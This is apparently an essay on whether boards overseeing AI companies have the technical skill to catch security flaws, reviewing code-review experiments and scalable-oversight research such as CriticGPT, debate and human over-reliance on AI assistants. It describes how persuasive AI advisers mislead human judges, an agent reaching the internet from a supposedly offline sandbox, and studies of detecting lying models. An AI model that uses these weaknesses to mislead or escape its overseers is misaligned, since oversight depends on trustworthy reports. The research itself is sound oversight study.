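OpenAI says Kolter researches AI safety and the robustness of machine learning models, including automated ways to test robustness. Robustness research often involves looking for inputs that make a model fail, which is similar to how a penetration tester thinks. Fortune notes that Nakasone led US Cyber Command. A commander doesn't normally write exploits, but he has presumably spent years questioning people who do, and so would have what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. This is a guess from a job title, as is everything else in the table. Biographies list the work people have been paid to do, but we can't tell from them whether a particular member would ask what the sandbox can connect to.

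Members also need to see the evidence. Fortune reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, Kolter may observe all meetings of the for-profit company's board and has access to the information the board gets about AI safety. He has more access than many outside reviewers, but a board may never receive the network diagram of a test environment.

Besides his appointment to OpenAI's committee, Christiano is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation noted that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The committee has therefore gained an expert in model evaluation who can no longer help the government with that work. If few people have this expertise, appointing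 one of them to an oversight body leaves another body short of it.

The Trust at Anthropic appoints directors to the company's board, now a majority of them, and advises on risks. Anthropic designed it for five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, Anthropic listed the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics, without mentioning AI safety.

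The trustee with the closest link to computer security was probably Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had directed Stanford's Cyber Initiative. He left within months to become Anthropic's head of global affairs, according to Anthropic. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists the other trustees at that point as Bernanke, the health executive Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat was still vacant.

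The count of zero out of four is somewhat misleading. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and has written about AI models giving different answers to the same research question. He can surely read an evaluation report and spot a weak statistic. The Trust also doesn't approve individual releases, so it has less need for someone who can read a test plan. But it must choose directors who can oversee those decisions, and trustees who lack technical knowledge are in the position of Goldman's novice when they choose a technical director.

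Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its members include Kenji Yoshino, a professor of constitutional law (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026, on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law), and Suzanne Nossel, who has written two books on free speech. Another member, Julie Owono, runs a digital rights organisation, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Ensuring AI Accountability*. None of the three has a stated background in security or machine learning. Three members can't represent the whole board, but their backgrounds suit decisions such as whether a video of violence has news value.

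A count of board members leaves out the staff who prepare their papers, and where those staff work within a company may matter as much as what they studied. In the Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety* (February 2026), Rumman Chowdhury described the ethics team she led at Twitter as an engineering unit inside the core product group. She thinks ethics teams do worse as pure policy or research arms because they have to wait for an invitation to discuss the product. Her account fits the login page case, since an ethics reviewer who works beside the developers can at least ask to see the code. But it is one person's experience, and Elon Musk still dissolved her team after he bought the company.

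### Independence or technical skill

Some members of the Oversight Board think their model would suit AI companies. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) sets out three main requirements, and technical skill is not one of them. The overseers must be independent of the company and represent different parts of the world. They must apply standards that the company can't change at its convenience, such as international human rights law. They must also publish their decisions with reasons, and the company must respond in public. To protect the overseers' independence, Yoshino and Lemos want funding that the company cannot take back and fixed terms that it cannot cut short without cause.

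By these standards, Yoshino and Lemos find Anthropic's Trust innovative but far too secretive. Its governing agreement is not public, trustees serve for only one year, and shareholders can override the Trust through powers that are poorly understood. Cuéllar's move from the Trust to the company's management, which they don't mention, seems to support their concern, because a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

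In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel makes a related case about the "constitution", the long document of values that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models in early 2026. She objects that it tells the model how to behave but gives users no rights. If Claude refuses a political question, for example, the user cannot appeal and may never learn why. She wants clear rules, explanations and a way to contest decisions, with an independent body that publishes its reasoning.

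All three writers serve on the Oversight Board, which they hold up as an example, so they have experience with it but also an interest in praising it. They readily admit its limits. Yoshino and Lemos report that the Board has made more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave a post up or take it down. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part.

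Their model fits content moderation because board members can look at the post themselves and easily understand it. They may need a translator or someone who knows the local politics, but the remaining disagreement is mostly about values, which lawyers and free-speech experts are good at handling. Nossel's refused question is similar. With a sandbox, by contrast, the evidence is a test plan, and a non-specialist can read all of it without noticing the problem. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that the technical questions differ, but argue that the problem of restraining private power is fundamentally the same. That argument applies only after somebody has noticed a problem that calls for restraint.

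Suppose, for illustration, that an independent board notices 10% of serious flaws and acts on 90% of those, so it stops 9% of all serious flaws. Making it perfectly independent would raise this to 10%, while giving it the skill to notice every flaw would raise it to 90%. Suppose instead that a company's technical panel notices 90% of flaws but acts on only 10% of those because it fears for its position. It also stops 9%, but more technical training would hardly help. Whether a body should first add engineers or strengthen its independence depends on whether it lacks skill or independence, and the membership records suggest that OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust would need different advice.

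Publication could make up for some missing skill. If a board publishes its reasons, an outside security engineer can point out that a system described as offline was still connected to a network. This is a good argument for publishing, but the decisions of OpenAI's committee are not public, according to a March 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Publication also works less well for security than for speech. A board can't publish the details of an unfixed vulnerability without helping attackers, and by the time it can, the model may already have used the flaw. The outside engineer also needs the network diagram, which is unlikely to be in the published reasons.

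Even skilled testers who find a flaw need someone with the power to delay the release. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible AI work at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

An independent board can hire specialists, as Yoshino and Lemos might point out, and it should. But it would still need someone with interactional expertise to deal with them. Adding one or two members with a security background would not reduce the board's independence. Yoshino and Lemos's list of minimum requirements covers funding and terms of office in detail, so it is strange that it omits security expertise.

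In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed a commitment with President Trump that also relies on company boards. Under it, each company should have an independent committee of directors to receive reports on problems and their fixes, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). That committee would need a member with a security background.

Another proposal would put the skills in separate organisations. A 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations suggests pairing an institution like RAND, which has national security expertise and can do classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. It argues that changing who sits on a board has never been enough. The pairing would provide both kinds of expertise without requiring either organisation to know the other's field. Someone would still have to explain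 to the civil rights lawyers why a software server matters, and to the security researchers why a person who signed a consent form may not have truly consented.

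## Experiments on people reviewing code for security flaws

Researchers give people code with known vulnerabilities, ask them to review it, and count how many they find. These experiments come closer than surveys or biographies to showing whether somebody would notice the flaw in the counselling study's login page. The participants are nearly always programmers, so the results show how well people review code they can at least read.

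In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection (the flaw in the login page) and two types of attack that misuse another visitor's browser. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that didn't exist, so reviewers probably differ partly in how readily they report a flaw. A manager who rewards people for the number of flaws they report should expect more false reports as well as more real ones.

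Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) cite that experiment in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* as a sign that manual review is not very effective at catching vulnerabilities. They wanted to know why reviewers miss them. A reviewer may not know what a vulnerability looks like, or may know but be thinking about something else.

### Attention and knowledge

Most of the 146 participants in the 2021 experiment worked in software, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. They reviewed a change to a program that manages employees' vacations, without knowing that the study was about security. The change contained one of two flaws, both of which come from trusting user input. For 80 participants, it was a SQL injection flaw. For the other 66, the code accepted a number without checking its range, so that a negative number benefited the user. For example, if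 a program subtracts booked days from a balance, booking minus five days adds five.

The SQL injection was much easier to find. In the first review, 52 of 80 people (65%) found it, while 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and let them look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number.

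Braz and colleagues think the difference arises because SQL injection is well known. It appears in textbooks and even in popular culture, so a programmer can recognise the pattern without working out the attack. The unchecked number has no such familiar pattern, so the reviewer has to imagine a user booking a vacation of negative length.

In this experiment, the people who missed a flaw got a warning and a second look at the same time, so some might have found it on the second look without the warning. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, and nobody who missed it the first time found it the second time. This suggests that rereading alone did little, although by then people were looking for something else.

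In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to groups. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users for a web service and contained two vulnerabilities. When a database command failed, the program wrote the whole command to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The program also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break.

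Of the 33 people who got ordinary instructions, one noticed the password in the log and seven noticed MD5. The researchers told another group of 41 that they were interested in security issues and gave them a definition of a vulnerability. In that group, 19 noticed the password and 25 noticed MD5.

The abstract reports that security instructions made reviewers eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but eight is the odds ratio. If we pool both flaws and all the groups that had security instructions, the share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times. This is still a very large effect for a couple of sentences of instruction.

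Together, the two experiments roughly separate attention from other factors. For the 2021 flaws, the table shows results for the same people in both reviews. For the 2022 flaws, it compares a group given ordinary instructions with a group given security instructions, so the middle column is a difference between groups.

| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Added by the prompt | Missed despite the prompt |
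|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Password in the log (2022) | 3% | 43% | 54% |
| MD5 (2022) | 21% | 40% | 39% |

The prompt prevented about half the misses for three of the four flaws, but only about an eighth for the unchecked number. So among programmers, inattention seems to explain roughly half of the gap on well-known flaws, and much less of the gap on a flaw that people have to work out for themselves.

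Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of the other half. Prompted participants who missed MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience, which makes sense because the code looks fine to someone who thinks MD5 is safe. Those who missed the password in the log were more likely to say they had overlooked it. In the 2021 experiment, people who never found the unchecked number blamed inattention more often than ignorance, but eight of them had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Braz and colleagues suggest counting that as a lack of security knowledge, which seems right. People are also not very good at judging why they missed something, and someone who doesn't know what an attack looks like can easily blame inattention.

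Of the four flaws, the password in the log is the most interesting for ethics reviewers, because a person can see that a log file shouldn't contain passwords without knowing any cryptography. The one participant who noticed it without a prompt worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about logging sensitive information. A prompted participant cited the GDPR. An ethics reviewer who knows data protection law would probably object as well, if somebody explained in plain English what the line of code does. For the flaw involving MD5, the explanation would also have to say that MD5 is broken.

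### Checklists and experience

Two other groups in the 2022 experiment got the same security instructions plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 items adapted from OWASP's code review guide. The other had seven items, all relevant to the code under review, and was designed to cover both flaws. With the long checklist, 46% of people found the password in the log and 57% found MD5. With the short one, 46% found the password and 68% found MD5 (28 of 41 people, which the paper misprints as 61%). Neither checklist led to significantly better results than the instructions alone.

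A checklist that nearly pointed out the flaws made surprisingly little difference. A question about weak cryptography does not help a reviewer who believes the cryptography is strong. One participant admitted, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". Others read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it.

Checklists may still be useful to ethics committees despite this result. Every participant who got a checklist also got instructions to look for security issues, so the experiment didn't test a checklist on its own. On a committee where nobody mentions security, a checklist could prompt members to consider it, as the instructions did here. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The results suggest that a committee would get most of the value from one prominent question about security, and that adding twenty more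 would be a poor substitute for a member who knows the answers.

In both experiments, neither years of professional software development nor years of using Java, the language of the code, had a significant effect after the researchers controlled for other factors. People who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code did better on the 2021 flaws and on the password in the log. Frequent code reviewers also did better in 2021. These correlations rely on self-reports, but they agree with the 2013 result. A board looking for a technical member should probably ask candidates what they have reviewed in the past year before asking how long they have worked in software.

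### Reviewers with an AI critic

An AI model could in principle help both when reviewers forget to check something, such as the error log, and when they lack security knowledge, such as that MD5 is broken. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large-scale test of this idea, in which OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on problems in code.

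The researchers needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder for the AI to find than ordinary ones. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. They could run the code and look things up.

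The experiment covered bugs in general, but the paper's example is a security flaw. A user had asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this check with a similarly named folder. A file in `/safedir-private`, for example, would pass because its path begins with the same characters. Like the login page, the function works for every ordinary request.

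Both CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews with fewer comments, then to missing knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular software library, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. Effort and attention again mattered more than knowledge, although this was the researchers' impression from reading the reviews.

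Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the AI alone and far more than unaided contractors. They raised false alarms and trivial complaints less often than the AI alone but more often than unaided contractors.

This happened because of how the contractors worked with CriticGPT. Those in the assisted group started with its comments already filled in. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added one of their own. Like the reviewer in the earlier calculation, they were mostly deciding which of the AI's flags to keep, and they did this clearly better than someone guessing. Nearly all of their improvement on the AI came from removing its mistakes rather than finding what it had missed.

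AI models have become much better at finding flaws since 2024, so the comparison between AI and contractors is now mainly of historical interest. How people use a list of AI comments has probably changed less. The contractors could tell false comments from true ones because they could read and run the code. A law professor who could do neither might delete comments from the same list at random, or more likely keep them all.

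Another result is closer to that situation because most of its tasks did not involve code. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated as flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who worked without criticism rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. However, the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had picked out, so those answers may have been worse to begin with. Some reviewers may also have agreed with a criticism because it sounded convincing.

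### Explaining a warning

Many companies already use scanners that flag suspicious code according to fixed rules, but the warnings are often so terse that developers ignore them. Researchers based mostly in Germany have built a tool called SAFE that leaves detection to the scanner and uses an AI model only to explain the warnings. An ethics committee would need something close to this.

In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), four experienced security trainers rated 90% of the LLM-generated explanations good or very good on accuracy. Relevance, which included whether an explanation suited the reader's level, got the most bad ratings, with 35% rated poor. The trainers wanted more general explanations for beginners.

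It is less clear that the explanations help people judge. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, first report a small study in which 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots of warnings and decided whether each vulnerability was real. Each participant saw warnings from both an early AI version of the tool and an ordinary scanner without AI explanations. The ten who started with the AI tool got 52% right with it and 56% right with the scanner. The ten who started with the scanner got 30% right with the AI tool and 24% with the scanner. Neither difference between the tools was significant. Johnson and colleagues attribute the large gap between the groups to the order of the tools, but with ten people in each, one group may just have been better at the task.

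The participants nevertheless preferred the AI explanations, rating them 4.24 out of 6 on average against 3.45 for the scanner's. They found the AI explanations clearer and thought these improved their understanding. This is a good reason not to evaluate AI assistance by asking people whether it helped. The early tool also sometimes explained a false alarm as if it were a real vulnerability, because the format required an explanation of what was wrong. A reader who can't check the code has little protection against being misled by a clear explanation of this kind.

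In the main experiment, 24 people used two versions of the tool on a Java application for exchanging health documents. The older version sent a single request to an AI model. The newer one used an AI agent that had to look up the scanner's rule and read the relevant code before explaining anything. Both versions used AI, so the experiment can't show whether AI explanations are better than none.

Participants judged 46% of the warnings correctly with the older version and 53% with the newer one, counting "unsure" as wrong. The difference was not significant. Excluding "unsure" answers, the figures were 56% and 63%. Half of the warnings across the two sets were real, so calling every warning real would have scored 50%. Participants did little better than that, and most were developers, students or other people in technical jobs. However, they had only fifteen minutes with each version and made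 124 of a possible 240 decisions, so Johnson and colleagues sensibly treat the result as uninformative.

The newer version may have helped more with repairs. Raters who didn't know which version a participant had used judged 41% of the proposed fixes correct with the newer version and 19% with the older one. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.069). If the improvement held up in a larger trial, it would be more useful to developers than to an ethics committee, which has to decide whether there is a problem and would leave the repair to someone else.

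People trusted the explanations almost equally whether or not they were shown the supporting evidence. In the interviews, they described the links to the code as a quick way to find the right line, which they then judged for themselves, and 20 of the 24 wanted the developer to make the final judgement. That is sensible for programmers, but the same links would not help an ethics reviewer who cannot read Java.

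### Novices and experts with the same AI

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, compared novices and experts at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does when only the compiled version is available. The 24 experts had an average of six years' experience and the 24 novices had two. Each person studied two programs that contained security flaws, one with AI assistance and one without, and explained in writing how an attacker could read a secret file. The AI could summarise a section of the program, suggest names for its parts, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions.

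Two researchers scored each explanation out of 8, and the team divided the score by the time taken. With AI, novices' rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of 98% before rounding. Their rate was no longer significantly different from the experts', which barely improved with AI.

This is the best evidence among these experiments that AI can narrow an expertise gap in security work, but it is weaker than "novices match experts" suggests. The score depends on speed as well as understanding, so a novice who understands a quarter of a program in 20 minutes scores higher than an expert who understands three quarters of it in 90. For a release decision, the expert's fuller understanding would be worth the extra 70 minutes. Finding no significant difference between groups of 24 also doesn't show that the groups were equal.

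The scoring also favoured the AI. Participants earned three points on one program and two on the other for recognising standard algorithms, such as a well-known encryption method. The security flaws themselves were worth only two points per program. The AI correctly named 85% of functions containing known algorithms, compared with 66% for people. On the other functions, the AI was right 57% of the time and people 65%, which was not a significant difference. Basque and colleagues report that the AI's mistakes about vulnerabilities sometimes harmed the experts' work.

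They also found that people who wrote more names and comments themselves tended to understand the program better, but found no such relationship for those the AI filled in. Writing a name may force a person to work out what the code does, or people who already understand a program may write more names. Six participants in Johnson and colleagues' experiment suspected the first explanation, since they wanted to keep reviewing findings themselves for the knowledge it gave them. If they are right, an AI model that does all the explaining could help a committee with the current application without preparing its members any better for the next one.

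### An experiment with ethics reviewers

None of the studies here tested reviewers trained in ethics. The closest were two managers from outside software development among the 24 participants in Johnson and colleagues' experiment, but their results are not reported separately. The novices in the reverse engineering study had two years' experience and had already used AI for this work, so they had far more relevant experience than most committee members.

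Ethics reviewers know less about code security than programmers do, and the existing results don't show how they would perform. A prompt helped programmers because many of them already knew about MD5 and only needed reminding, which wouldn't work for someone who has never heard of it. AI assistance might help ethics reviewers more than programmers, since novices gained more than experts, or it might help them less, since programmers checked the AI against their own reading of the code.

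An experiment could extend the test with mock applications suggested earlier by giving the same material to ethics committee members, programmers who don't specialise in security, and security specialists. The material should be what a committee receives, such as a study application, a data management plan or a test plan for an AI agent, with the relevant code attached. Some applications would contain a planted security flaw, like the login page or the "offline" sandbox. Others would have a planted ethics problem, such as a lecturer recruiting their own students. Some would be sound, so that a reviewer couldn't get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

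Within each profession, the researchers would randomly assign people to review as usual, to review with a request to look for security risks, or to review with the same request and an AI model. Comparing the first two groups would show how much of the gap is due to attention, and comparing the last two would show how much the AI adds. As in sandwiching, the AI should also review every application alone. Some of the AI's findings should be false but written as fluently as the true ones, to test whether reviewers can tell them apart.

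The planted ethics problems would show whether committee members miss more of them when they also look for security risks. A member who spends half an hour on a network diagram has less time for the consent form, and an instruction to look for security risks could make people miss the problem with the lecturer. The specialists' results would also show how much worse they are than committee members at finding ethics problems.

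The number of participants needed depends on how badly people do without help. If assistance raised the share of reviewers who find a flaw from 20% to 50%, about 40 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If it raised the share only from 5% to 15%, about 140 per group would be needed. The two European surveys reached 147 and 108 committee members, so recruiting enough of them would be difficult but not unrealistic. Having each person review several applications would reduce the number needed.

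A committee member who can't read the code but writes "please have a security engineer check what this server connects to" has done the job well, even without finding the flaw. The researchers should count such requests as successes when the application has a security flaw. They should also record how often people make them when it doesn't, because there are too few specialists to check every application.

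## Experiments in which non-specialists judge expert answers with AI help

Researchers have run experiments similar to that one outside security. They ask people about advanced science, stories the people have not read, or technologies they have barely heard of, give them help from an AI model, and check their answers against specialists or an answer key. Many of the participants are students or crowdworkers, so they resemble a law professor reading a line of SQL more than the programmers in the code review studies did.

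### Searching the web and asking a model

Looking things up helps non-specialists little when the questions are hard enough. In 2023, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that a web search would not give away the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-specialists with unrestricted web access spent more than half an hour on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People who had a doctorate in the field, or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors found later. After correcting for lucky guesses, the non-specialists could answer about 12% of the questions and the specialists about 53%.

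Most technical questions are easier to look up than those in GPQA. A committee member who searches for "MD5" will learn within a minute that it is broken. GPQA is a better guide to questions like whether a particular sandbox is secure, where nobody has written down the answer and finding it requires putting several facts together.

In their 2022 sandwiching study, Bowman and colleagues had people chat with an AI model instead of using a search engine. Four participants per task answered either exam questions from many subjects or questions about a short story they had only five minutes to look through. The last column of the table gives published estimates for specialists on the exam questions and for people who read the stories without a time limit.

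| Task | People alone | Model alone (best method) | People with the model | Specialists or unhurried readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Questions about a story | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

The chat closed a little over half of the gap on the exam questions and nearly two thirds of it on the stories. Participants learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, as a true-or-false question, and cleared the conversation between questions so that the model's earlier responses would not influence later ones.

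The participants also became overconfident. On 84 of the exam questions, their pooled answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

The questioning may not have helped much. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes the same data and finds that participants did worse on the exam questions when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. This doesn't show that questioning a model is harmful, because people probably ask more when a question is hard. Still, participants may have mostly answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That would be enough to outperform both the person alone and the model alone if they know different things, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who knows nothing about the subject.

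### How a debate exposes an error

If a single assistant is wrong, its user may have no way of noticing. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than either picks the winner.

For example, a lawyer might judge a debate over whether an AI agent could reach the internet from the sandbox that the test plan describes as offline. One debater has to argue that it couldn't, and quotes the plan's statement that the machine has no internet connection. The other can win only by finding a way out, so it quotes a later passage about a server that supplies software. The first replies that this server is inside the company. The second then quotes a line from the server's settings that lets it connect to outside websites.

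The lawyer would never have found that line, but only has to judge whether the first debater has a good answer to it. A debater that can expect such a reply also gains little from making a false claim. Irving and colleagues therefore hoped that training models to win debates would make them truthful, as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges had to answer questions about a science fiction story that only the debaters could read. In each round, debaters could show the judges short quotations totaling at most about 2% of the story, which the software verified as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates, and 74% of the time when they heard from a single adviser, whom the researchers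 had assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser. Even in the debates between humans, 46% of the judges' mistakes came after the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In the sandbox example, the lawyer would not learn about the server if the second debater overlooked it.

AI debaters soon improved. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection, with models such as GPT-4 Turbo as debaters and 21 trained people who had not read the stories as judges. The judges scored 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% with a debate. People who have read the stories score at least 89%, so debate brought the judges almost to their level.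 Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, this time with AI judges. Judges became more accurate when both debaters grew more persuasive, and less accurate when a single adviser did. If a board hears about a new model only from the people who built it, a more persuasive presentation may therefore leave the board less able to tell whether the model is safe.

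### Debate with nothing to quote

The judges in the story experiments could reason as well as anyone and lacked only the story's text, which the debaters could quote to them. But an ethics reviewer can't interpret the server's settings even when given all of them.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied other kinds of gap, including those in mathematics, logic and GPQA's science questions, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but giving the judge the text worked better. On questions without a hidden text, judges did about as well answering alone as they did after a debate. One judge gained slightly from debate, another showed no clear change, and the weakest and strongest did worse.

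Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is not hard when the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also examined cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people use an AI model. The adviser then convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, the judge caught many more of the model's errors, but also rejected more of its correct answers.

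Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, again used human judges, but without a hidden text. Their 507 participants answered questions about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Each participant chose between two statements and, in the main condition, chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

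The paper's title overstates what these figures show. The debate group began below 50%, so it would have improved even by guessing at random after reading. The percentages correspond to about 92 people, and in a group of that size 58% is not clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues also gave the questions to five commercial AI models, which got between 85% and 93% right without any debate.

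Their results on groups may be more useful to a committee. Accuracy after the debate reached 65% when the researchers combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, but it stayed at about 62% when judges discussed the debate in groups. A chair could reasonably ask members to write down their verdict, and how sure they are of it, before anyone speaks.

People who already hold strong views can be harder to help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which judges with prior beliefs about COVID-19 assessed claims about it. After a debate, human judges were right 70% of the time, while AI models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 79% of the time.

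### When the assistant is wrong

People over-rely on an assistant when, on the cases it gets wrong, they do worse with it than they would alone. Average accuracy can hide this, because people who copy an assistant that is usually right will improve on average even while they lose the ability to catch its mistakes.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured over-reliance directly in *Human-AI Complementarity*. At Google DeepMind, they built an AI fact-checker and asked crowdworkers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 88% of the time and individual people 75%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60% of the time, against 71% for a majority vote of people. It therefore makes sense to send those sentences to people, and the question was what those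 people should see.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one group saw none of it. On the 280 sentences, members of this unaided group were right 71% of the time when the fact-checker was right and 62% when it was wrong. A group that saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict was right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong. Over all 280 sentences, its improvement over the unaided group was not significant. The interface had warned people in several places that the information could mislead them.

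One group saw only the search results and the quotations the fact-checker had picked out. They scored 79% when the fact-checker was right and 64% when it was wrong, so the help raised their accuracy in the first case without lowering it in the second. This was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. When people judged the doubtful sentences with this help and the AI judged the rest, accuracy on the full set reached 91%, higher than either achieved alone.

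By a later round, the crowdworkers had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with the verdict and its confidence made them less accurate. An assistant that suits a new committee member may therefore no longer suit the same person a year later.

In *Confirmation bias*, participants read answers from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then looked for evidence online. Searching made them more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. The participants in Jain and colleagues' best group also relied on online evidence, but they hadn't seen a verdict first. That seems a likely reason for the difference in results, though the tasks also differed in other ways. In another experiment from *Confirmation bias*, reading arguments for both possible answers made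 people more accurate when the model was wrong, but didn't improve their accuracy overall.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting an unsafe plan by an AI agent or telling whether a model was lying. The study collected ratings from 416 crowdworkers and treated the most common answer among three people as a committee's verdict. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the 3,957 items, and an AI model was right on 65.3%. On nearly 13% of the items, the committee was right and the model was wrong, so people had a lot to contribute.

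AI assistance made committees less accurate on the items that the model got wrong. One assistant offered three possible answers in random order, with reasons for each. Committees that used it were right on 21% of these items, against 37% without help. Another assistant split each task into smaller questions, and accuracy on these items fell from 36% to 22%. Committees with either assistant did better on the items the model got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

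The results for unsafe plans are the most troubling. Unaided committees recognised 90% of the detailed unsafe plans, while assisted committees recognised 81% or 85%, depending on the assistant. The crowdworkers were already good at this task, and assistance seems to have led them to abandon some correct answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove that assistance caused the drop, but the drop matches what Jain and colleagues found when they compared separate groups of raters.

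Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that they obtained no ethics review and that their materials included no explicit consent procedure or content warning, though some items dealt with deception and potentially harmful acts. An ethics reviewer would have raised this immediately, which makes it a small example of the reverse gap, where the researchers lack expertise that a reviewer has.

### Beating the better of the two

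*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 370 comparisons from 106 studies across many fields. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tests with different scoring could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

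Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. They found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

Only 171 of the new comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is much less certain. It is also slightly biased against the combination, because the analysts pick the better performer after seeing the scores, and part of any lead is luck. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Still, the agreement between two almost entirely separate sets of studies is good evidence that people usually add less to a strong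 AI than one would hope.

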